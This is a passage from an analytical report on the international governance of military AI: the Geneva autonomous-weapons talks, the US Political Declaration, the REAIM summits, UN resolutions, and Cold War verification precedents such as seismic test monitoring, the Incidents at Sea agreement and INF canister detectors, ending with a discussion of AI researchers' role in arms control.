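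Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much to each army's judgement. For example, a drone might recognise a surrendering soldier in 95 per cent of its tests. Humanitarian law forbids attacking that soldier but gives no figure for how reliable the software must be before a commander can trust it. One government might accept 95 per cent, while another might require a human check. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the need for this judgement, but it would also ban a system that might one day be better than frightened infantry at recognising surrender.

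Governments also disagree about accountability. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that some governments wanted new rules to close what they saw as gaps in accountability. The adopted text states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but it does not settle who is responsible when a trained operator uses an approved weapon as instructed and it still kills the wrong people. The operator may have made no mistake that a court could punish. A treaty could require governments to investigate such cases and keep the necessary records. The December draft required states to have ways of investigating possible violations, and France said in September that the practical side of accountability needed more work.

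The objection that existing law is enough would be stronger if governments agreed on how it applies. The American delegation itself told the September meeting that the group needed more time to work that out. But this disagreement is a reason for clearer rules, which need not be binding.

Russia goes further than the United States by insisting that each state should decide what form human control takes. That would leave little of an international standard, since a government could count almost any procedure as human control.

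### China's narrow ban

China falls between the two camps. Reaching Critical Will reports that China said in 2023 it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous lethal weapons once governments agree on a definition and "conditions are ripe". Such a ban could be narrow, since the Chinese experts' glossary classes only indiscriminate weapons that nobody can stop as "unacceptable".

Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could recall and that might attack their own troops, so China's military would give up very little under the ban. The ban would also add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

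China can therefore support a treaty in principle while keeping most of the weapons that other supporters want to restrict. At the September meeting it welcomed the group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without saying whether that mandate should lead to a treaty. It abstained in the October vote in New York.

The agreed definition, which China accepted along with everyone else, covers weapons with an off switch. This makes China's position harder to maintain, but China could still argue that a treaty should regulate the wider class and ban only the narrower one. The draft has roughly that structure, which leaves room for a bargain with countries such as France and Switzerland.

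### Moving the talks to New York

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country could block a decision there to start negotiations. In 2025 Austria and 30 co-sponsors proposed the text that became resolution 80/57. The Assembly's First Committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

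The resolution left the talks in Geneva. The Assembly urged the Convention's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". It also encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but arranged none, although 96 states had attended consultations in New York that May. The October 2026 text, which 163 states voted for, was stronger because it called on the parties to move to negotiations.

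The 163 governments that cast those votes may not all be willing to leave Geneva. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but told the September meeting that moving the work elsewhere would deepen divisions. France also said it could accept a negotiating mandate, and offered to look for one that everyone could support. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the Convention "the only optimal" forum and accuses supporters of the Assembly process of trying to open a parallel track.

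Russia has an obvious interest in keeping the talks in a forum where it holds a veto. India, Japan and South Korea make a better argument for staying there, that rules need to include the countries that build the weapons. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan joined a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea, it would accept limits on its own forces while those neighbours accepted none.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least 18, call a conference on a new protocol even if others object. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the Convention by consensus. So a majority could probably convene the conference but not adopt a protocol over objections.

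### A separate treaty, as with landmines

Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the Convention before. In 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty banning them, which was signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists 107 states taking part in the Dublin conference. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not take part.

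Negotiations within the Convention had a poor record in the same years. Its parties worked for five years on other kinds of mines but failed to agree on a protocol in 2006. Austria's delegate complained about the failure, according to a United Nations record of the meeting.

A treaty can affect countries that never join. The United States stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, yet its forces used almost no such mines in the following decades, though it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland accepted the ban in a safer period but have since left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the mines.

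A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face more pressure than the ban on anti-personnel mines did. Most armies had other ways to do what those mines did. They may find autonomy harder to give up, because a drone that can finish its mission alone still works when an enemy jams its radio link. Campaigners against mines could also show photographs of minefields and injured children, but a photograph of a drone may not show whether it chose its own target or a pilot steered it.

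A separate treaty would make most sense if its supporters mainly wanted to bind themselves and stigmatize uses such as machines hunting people. It would do much less to directly restrain the American, Russian and Chinese militaries if their governments did not join. The seven countries pressing for a quick protocol have reason to keep trying in Geneva until 2028, because the talks have already produced a definition that all three governments accept. If the group deadlocks again, willing states could still use that definition in their own treaty and restore the ban on unpredictable weapons that other states removed.

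## Voluntary declarations on military AI

Two voluntary efforts cover software that recommends targets to an officer, which would fall outside the rules drafted in Geneva. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The same year, the Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced three more texts. The United States has since stopped work on its Declaration, and neither it nor China endorsed the latest summit text.

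### What the American Declaration asks of armies

American officials announced the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and released a revised version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the revised text paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop it, so their commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant but not an independent assessment.

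The Declaration applies to all "military AI capabilities". According to Steene and Jenks, these include weapons, decision-support systems, intelligence software and even programs for payroll and promotions. Its ten measures include the following:

- Governments should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully.
- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences.
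- Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should test it for those uses throughout its life.
- The people who use a system, or approve its use, should understand its limits well enough to avoid automation bias.
- Forces should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsing governments also promise to carry out the measures, publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, and keep meeting.

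None of the Declaration's ten measures forbids a use of AI. But the measure on training covers what the person in control needs to know, which the nuclear pledges leave out. An officer who has learned that a targeting program often mistakes farm machinery for rocket launchers can check for that error before approving a strike, though the Declaration doesn't specify how much time she should have to do so.

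The requirement for well-defined uses could also be demanding. An army might use the same general-purpose language model to summarise intelligence reports and to draft strike options. To follow the Declaration, it would have to define and test each use separately.

The Declaration asks only for "appropriate" testing, safeguards and care by personnel. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, but each government decides how strict. Outsiders also have no right to check. The Declaration calls for AI systems that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, which Steene and Jenks specify means a country's own personnel.

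The United States was mostly asking other countries to do what it already did. The measure on unintended bias comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and the measure on senior officials resembles the reviews that a Pentagon directive already required for autonomous weapons.

### The nuclear clause disappears

The February version also included a commitment for states to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

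The revision weakened some parts of the declaration but broadened its treatment of international law. The February text, the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), opened by applying humanitarian law to AI in armed conflict. The November text kept that point and added that every military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

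Steene and Jenks do not discuss the missing clause. A plausible reason for its removal is that it required nothing of most endorsers, which have no nuclear weapons, and might have deterred governments that did not want to seem to accept other countries' arsenals. The three Western nuclear powers had already made the promise elsewhere, so they lost little by removing it. But the removal also ended an attempt to get more countries to adopt wording that covers warning and advice as well as the launch decision.

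Without the clause, the Declaration gained supporters quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the number at 47 later that month, and it passed 50 the following year. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* pointed out that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not among the first endorsers. The countries whose restraint would matter most to the United States in a war had therefore made no commitment under the Declaration.

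The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. In these groups, officials could compare how they tested systems, trained operators and assigned responsibility. By July 2026, the Trump administration had suspended American work on the Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. It could do this without giving notice or asking anyone's consent, because the Declaration creates no legal duties. Other endorsers can still follow the measures, but the United States is no longer organising the work.

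### Three summits, with fewer endorsers at the third

The REAIM summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. Russia has not been invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. South Korea hosted the second summit and Spain hosted the third, which the organisers postponed from September 2025 to February 2026.

| Summit | Text adopted | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
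| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was easy to accept. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called it "modest" and reported that human rights experts complained it was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones.

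The Seoul Blueprint listed 20 actions. Just Security reported that China rejected it mainly because of a passage on keeping people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed that humans should control that decision. China is therefore unlikely to have objected to the basic principle. It may have disliked the Blueprint's wording, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington rather than in a document organised by two American allies.

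The Pathways text, which REAIM (2026) adopted at A Coruña, is more practical than its predecessors. It recommends that armies keep audit trails, report incidents, and give operators structured training before they use a system in the field. If a missile hit the wrong building, an audit trail could show investigators what the software had recommended, which data it had used and how long the operator had taken to approve the strike. The text also suggests that governments consider crisis-communication arrangements and, where security allows, visits to each other's facilities.

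It says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the system's function, its technical limits and the people using it, including whether they are tired. This is more realistic than simply requiring a human in the loop, since an exhausted officer who approves a strike would meet that requirement. But a government that wanted to minimise human involvement could also cite these factors.

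Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the text on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, including three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan. Ukraine is also listed, so fighting a war with AI does not by itself keep a government from endorsing such a text. DailyAI had suggested otherwise when Ukraine was missing from the American declaration. Iceland and Panama, which have no armies and so had little to change, are on the list too.

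Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) suggests that the effort also lost momentum during the delay. If Afina is right, governments become more reluctant to sign voluntary texts as the commitments become more specific, just as they do with treaties. But three summits are too few to separate that effect from the effect of US-European tensions in early 2026.

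An independent commission created by the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pathways text doesn't mention nuclear weapons at all. RSIS finds this unsurprising, since nuclear states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That would explain why they rejected a treaty, but the United States had accepted a non-binding line on nuclear weapons in Seoul, so it doesn't explain why that was dropped too. The organisers may have hoped that leaving it out would bring China back, but China did not return.

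The REAIM summits have continued after losing the superpowers' support. Kenya plans to host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, and Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

### The subject moves to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly, where they could reach governments that had not endorsed the summit texts. Their first resolution, 79/239, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for it. The Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

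Only 31 member states replied, while 73 had answered a similar survey on autonomous weapons the year before, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. They infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. Many of the governments that voted for the resolution evidently had little to say yet about software that helps officers choose targets. Guterres published the results in June 2025 and recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states.

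The second resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States voted against it this time, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China voted in favour.

The text's main practical step was a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything, far short of the centralised global control of AI that the American delegation warned of. But the Americans had some reason to expect that other governments would want more. Guterres had already recommended a dedicated process, and participants at the meeting discussed options as strong as a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. The Assembly cannot impose such a ban on the United States, however, and by not attending the meeting, the United States gave up its chance to argue against one.

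The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, participants also considered exchanging information and making a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) reports that governments were still debating what "AI in the military domain" means. They agreed on little beyond continuing the talks.

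Most wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission instead. The Commission works by consensus, so Russia could block any result. It had also been unable to hold formal meetings in 2026 because the United States objected to discussing emerging technologies there. Just Security calls the proposal mischievous. It also suggests that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part in a new group, although the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show that such a rule can have serious drawbacks.

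A third resolution won 171 votes in the Assembly's First Committee on 30 October 2026. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). These large majorities are evidence that governments support discussion, but not that they support particular limits. Nearly four times as many governments voted for the 2026 resolution as have endorsed the Pathways text.

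The United States still supports some UN work on the subject. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said at a UN press conference in October 2026 that the institute had opened a centre on AI, peace and security that June with money from all five recognised nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow seem willing to fund research that creates no obligations. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, whose design choices help determine whether an army can use their software predictably and lawfully.

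### The case for voluntary norms

Supporters' best argument for a voluntary declaration is that states can agree on it quickly. The Declaration had 47 endorsers about nine months after its first draft, while the parties in Geneva have spent 13 years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. A voluntary text is also easier to revise when the technology changes, and it can cover decision-support software, which no foreseeable treaty would restrict.

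A voluntary text can call for legal review where treaty duties are unclear. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. It is less clear that this duty covers a program that only ranks targets for an officer. The American Declaration avoids this problem because its measure on legal reviews applies to all military AI. The Pathways text is narrower and calls for reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", much as the protocol does.

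Many of the recommended practices also serve an army's own interests. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves if their adversaries don't. This dilemma applies much more to some measures than to others. Testing, for example, is worth the time and money even if rivals don't promise to do it too. An army that finds that its image-recognition software fails in snow can fix the fault before its drones attack the wrong vehicles.

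A commander who spends ten minutes checking each target may lose to one who spends ten seconds, so an army has a reason to take longer only if its enemy does too. Likewise, a state has a reason to keep AI out of an enemy's nuclear command networks only if the enemy shows the same restraint. Voluntary norms can spread good engineering among governments that already want reliable weapons, but they help much less where restraint puts a state at a disadvantage and each side must trust the other.

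In *'Machine warfare is coming'*, Yang reports a more hopeful view from Geiss, who told an audience at Tsinghua University that a global convention was unrealistic for now but that countries broadly agreed on core principles, including human control over the use of force and keeping AI out of nuclear command. The claim about nuclear command goes too far, since India has defended AI's possible benefits there and an American commander has spoken of bringing it into nuclear systems. Geiss also suggested that the United States and China agree not to cross certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Such a moratorium would require mutual trust, which the voluntary texts have not created.

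### Have the declarations changed what armies do?

Critics object that voluntary norms bind nobody and that a new government can abandon them. The United States is their clearest example. The Biden administration wrote the Declaration and endorsed the first two summit texts, but the Trump administration suspended work on the Declaration, declined to endorse the third text and skipped the UN meeting in Geneva.

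An endorser of the Declaration can simply stop sending officials to meetings, whereas leaving a treaty usually involves a formal process. Five European countries have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which requires a departing state to give formal notice and explain its reasons to the other parties. The state normally remains bound for another six months, during which its allies can object and its own politicians can debate the decision.

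A government can abandon an international text without changing what its military does. The Pentagon's requirement for senior officials to review autonomous weapons came from its own directive, so suspending the Declaration did not repeal it. These reviews are also poor evidence that the Declaration worked, because the United States would have held them anyway.

The same problem arises with other endorsers. Britain issued a detailed directive on dependable AI for its defence ministry and armed forces in November 2024, a year after the Declaration, but the directive carried out a British policy from June 2022. Steene and Jenks also note that the Declaration's measure on bias closely resembles a principle NATO had already adopted, so the alliance's members were promising something they had already accepted.

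Better evidence would come from a country with no earlier policy. If its army began testing software against defined uses after endorsing the Declaration, and officials cited the Declaration in the new rules, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the Declaration led to the testing. The evidence would be stronger still if the army delayed or withdrew a system because it failed those tests, since written rules may not affect what soldiers use.

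Endorsers of the Declaration promised to publish information about its implementation, which could have made such comparisons routine. But the Declaration sets no deadline or common format, and each government decides which information is "appropriate". The Pathways text likewise encourages governments to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where national security allows. Endorsers could make a modest improvement by publishing a short annual report listing the rules they had introduced, the number of systems they had reviewed and how many they had changed or rejected. Other governments could then see which endorsers had taken steps beyond signing, and endorsers would not have to reveal how any weapon worked.

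## How technical experts shaped Cold War agreements

Geiss's idea that scientists should define technical thresholds for the United States and China has Cold War precedents. In 1958, scientists from East and West worked out how to detect nuclear tests. In 1972, naval officers wrote rules for encounters at sea, and in the late 1980s engineers found a way to tell a banned missile from a permitted one inside a sealed canister. In 2026, two researchers at an American government laboratory argued that AI specialists should do similar work. The Cold War cases suggest that these specialists could help a great deal with some limits on AI and very little with others.

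### The Conference of Experts, 1958

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a public issue. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, so it wanted to stop testing first and arrange monitoring later. The United States wanted monitoring first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In April 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that experts meet to study how to detect tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans thought it would show whether a treaty was feasible.

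The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder because earthquakes also send waves through the ground, and the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier.

The experts' method for telling explosions from earthquakes depended on which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations first moves down. The experts decided that at least five stations had to record a clear first movement before anyone could rule out an explosion.

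That rule let the delegations calculate how many monitoring posts a test ban would need, rather than argue about trust. The Soviets had proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT). The delegations then raised the threshold to five kilotons and settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that only an inspection could explain.

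The CIA later declassified *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference. The Soviets initially overestimated how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests, and the Soviets accepted their shorter distances. The Soviets later accepted foreign observers on sampling flights over their territory, 15 to 20 monitoring posts inside the country, and the principle of on-site inspection. Scoville thought they made these concessions because they wanted an agreement. Good data gave them a reason to concede, but might not have persuaded a government that wanted the talks to fail.

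The experts did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to consider each case and every member to have a veto. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a control system and a halt to testing "on the basis of the experts' report".

### New data and the "big hole"

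In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States held another series of underground tests, Hardtack II. The seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as the Rainier data had led scientists to expect, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kilotons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that senior officials agreed in late December that the data "required" them to reopen the question.

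Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then worked out how a country might hide a test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is weaker. Latter calculated that this could weaken the wave by a factor of up to 300. A White House panel thought a factor of ten more likely, which would still make a 50-kiloton bomb look like a five-kiloton one.

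The Soviets were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a treaty was studying how to evade one. They accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. Small explosions in cavities supported Latter's idea, though the effect was weaker than calculated. Building a cavity also proved difficult. By 1965 one American project had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a very small test without starting construction.

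The Soviets at first refused to consider the Hardtack data because the instruments were not the models that the experts had specified. They also objected, with better reason, that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. A joint working group met in late 1959 to resolve the dispute, but it ended with separate Soviet, British and American statements.

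The evidence is mixed on whether the Americans were using the science to stall. The signals were weaker than expected, and the officials who reopened the question also set up a panel to improve the network. But the December memorandum shows that they also discussed which issue would make the United States look best if the talks collapsed, and settled on monitoring. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, was already proposing to ban only tests in the atmosphere. A government can delay a treaty without falsifying any findings if it insists on resolving each new uncertainty before it signs. The Soviet complaint about instruments could have the same effect.

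The gloomiest estimates turned out to be wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. One of the errors lay in the formula for converting an explosion's seismic magnitude, *m*, into its yield in kilotons, *Y*. Richards and Zavales give the early formula and two later ones:

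| Test site | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, as estimated in 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, as published in 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, as published in 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | About 2.5 kilotons |

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted that threshold a month later, but not the American terms for inspections. Neither government knew that the threshold would have limited explosions at the later Soviet test site to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada.

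### A treaty without underground tests

Most of the remaining argument was about the number of inspections. The Americans asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later came down to between eight and ten, while the Soviets offered two or three. At a 1962 Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations. Both governments took up the idea, but the Americans wanted at least seven stations in the Soviet Union and the Soviets would accept only three. Seismologists could estimate how many events would go unidentified, but that did not settle how much risk of cheating a country should accept.

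In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty required no inspections, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

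Doubts about seismology were only part of the reason for this outcome. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections, the US Senate probably would not have approved a complete ban. But the doubts helped the ban's opponents, and the science improved too late to resolve them. In the early 1960s seismologists discovered that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions do. By the end of the decade they could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

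The two governments handled a later dispute differently. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but doubts about verification delayed its ratification for years, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviets had "likely" broken the limit. In 1987, according to The Moscow Times (2018), the two sides agreed that each would measure a nuclear test at the other's site. Local measurements mattered because, judging by later formulas, applying the Nevada formula to a lawful 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would have given an estimate of more than 450 kilotons.

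### The Incidents at Sea agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships collided, and their crews harassed each other with close passes and threatening manoeuvres. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviets accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and avoided political publicity. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

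The officers had help from politicians. According to a book review published by Air University, the US Air Force's college system, the State Department made the first approach, and President Richard Nixon's planned visit to Moscow made the talks more urgent. The Soviets apparently also feared that their own inexperienced officers might start a confrontation.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main rules of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement require ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic, and keep a safe distance from vessels they are watching. Writing such rules takes knowledge of seamanship. An officer who has commanded a ship knows which movements look like preparations for an attack and how much room a ship needs to turn.

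The agreement needed no inspectors because it governed conduct the other side could see. If a destroyer cut across a cruiser's path, the cruiser's crew would know at once, and neither navy had to reveal what was on board. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review compliance. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes part of the agreement's success to this arrangement, because the officers who managed the agreement might also have to carry it out at sea.

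The agreement made encounters less dangerous but did not end the incidents. *Book Review Incidents at Sea American Confrontations* (Bogart, 2018) cites a count of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, although this includes encounters with the Chinese navy, which the agreement does not cover. American and Russian delegations were still holding the annual consultations in July 2019 (U.S. Navy, 2019).

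Governments could write similar rules for AI-controlled drones. If a rule required a drone to stay at least two kilometres from a foreign warship, the ship's crew could check the distance by radar without knowing anything about the drone's software. They could not check a rule that a person must approve every attack, because a drone under human control may fly exactly like one that has chosen its own target.

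### Counting warheads through a canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a much longer range. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviets planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

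The solution was to measure the neutrons that came through the missile canister, because three warheads give off a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases to establish each pattern. The two governments' rules appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The Soviets would present nine canisters of each type, and the Americans would choose two of each for the Soviets to measure while the Americans watched. The Americans would then choose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, to confirm which missile was inside.

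In later inspections, the team could take readings at up to 14 points around a canister and compare each with the SS-25 figure for that point. If the SS-25 figure was 100, any reading from 50 to 150 was acceptable. If any reading fell outside its acceptable range, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even if every canister passed, the inspectors could choose one for the Soviets to open.

The inspected country also had to trust the detector. The Americans brought three detectors to the Soviet Union, and the Soviets bought one and had 30 days to examine it before deciding whether to allow the others. The two governments also limited how American inspectors could use an X-ray machine at the Votkinsk missile factory. The inspectors could X-ray only an agreed part of the missile, and if an image showed more, they had to erase it and start again.

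The SS-20 was banned because of its range, which the neutron detector did not measure. The detector worked because the SS-20 also had more warheads than the permitted missile, and inspectors could detect that difference from outside the canister. An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed the test, so the right to have a canister opened was a useful safeguard.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the detectors, reports that inspectors later used them under START and New START to confirm that objects were not nuclear. The detectors were a reliable way to check one commitment under the INF Treaty, but the treaty still ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a different banned missile.

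### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements, such as those from neutron detectors, against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent method for predicting whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research.

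They are right that software has no close equivalent of a neutron count. But they ask more of AI verification than the INF detector provided. The detector only helped to show which type of missile was in a canister, and could not predict whether the Soviets would fire it. An AI agreement might likewise depend on a narrower fact that inspectors could measure, if researchers can find one. Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether the computing power that goes into a military system is a good guide to its dangers. It may be a poor guide for small weapons, since a drone can recognise a truck with a fairly modest model.

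They also claim that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries used today's language models. This is too strong, because countries could still enforce rules about conduct, like those for ships. A navy can protest about a dangerous manoeuvre whatever caused it.

One objection to giving AI researchers the lead is that they know little about diplomacy or war. Before the 1958 conference, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe judged that a test ban would bring large political advantages, though the panel included no diplomats or political scientists. Opponents of a ban used this in their arguments. Naval officers were better placed than physicists to write rules for ships, and people who have worked in warning centres may know better than programmers when an officer needs more time. Fujimoto and Benz partly accept the objection, since they want AI researchers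 to work with diplomats and military leaders. They want researchers to lead mainly on technical research, a more modest proposal than their title suggests.

The history of seismology is a good reason to fund research on AI verification before governments are ready to negotiate. Before 1960, the US government spent only about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. After the dispute over the Hardtack nuclear tests, a panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided money on that scale. It paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, which helped seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes. If the government had spent the money five years earlier, its negotiators would have had better answers in 1963.

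AI researchers may also have interests of their own. Many work for companies that sell to armed forces, and Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, though they write that their views are not its official position. The American experts of 1958 had a stake too. A White House record published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, shows that the president's science advisers had already decided that a test ban would be to America's technical advantage before one of them, James Fisk, led the American delegation. The Soviets could still accept Western findings when they had the data to check them, and such checking is a better safeguard than looking for experts with no stake in the result.

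Secrecy makes such checking much harder for military AI. University researchers cannot examine the software in a missile-warning centre, and researchers who have access cannot publish what they find. These restrictions also limit today's unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Fujimoto and Benz propose that governments agree on which parts of a system to show inspectors, such as its code, its training data or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But a rival with a copy of the weights could run the model, whereas nobody could build an SS-25 from a few neutron readings.

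Seismologists could spend 30 years improving their formula for the Soviet test site because its geology stayed the same, but a military might replace an AI model before negotiators had agreed on how to test it.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. After decades of talks, it still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war, and they expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a reason to look for a verification method, but it does not show that researchers will find one. Even if researchers fail, they could tell diplomats which promises nobody would be able to check, ideally before a government relied on them.

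## What simulated crises show about AI advice

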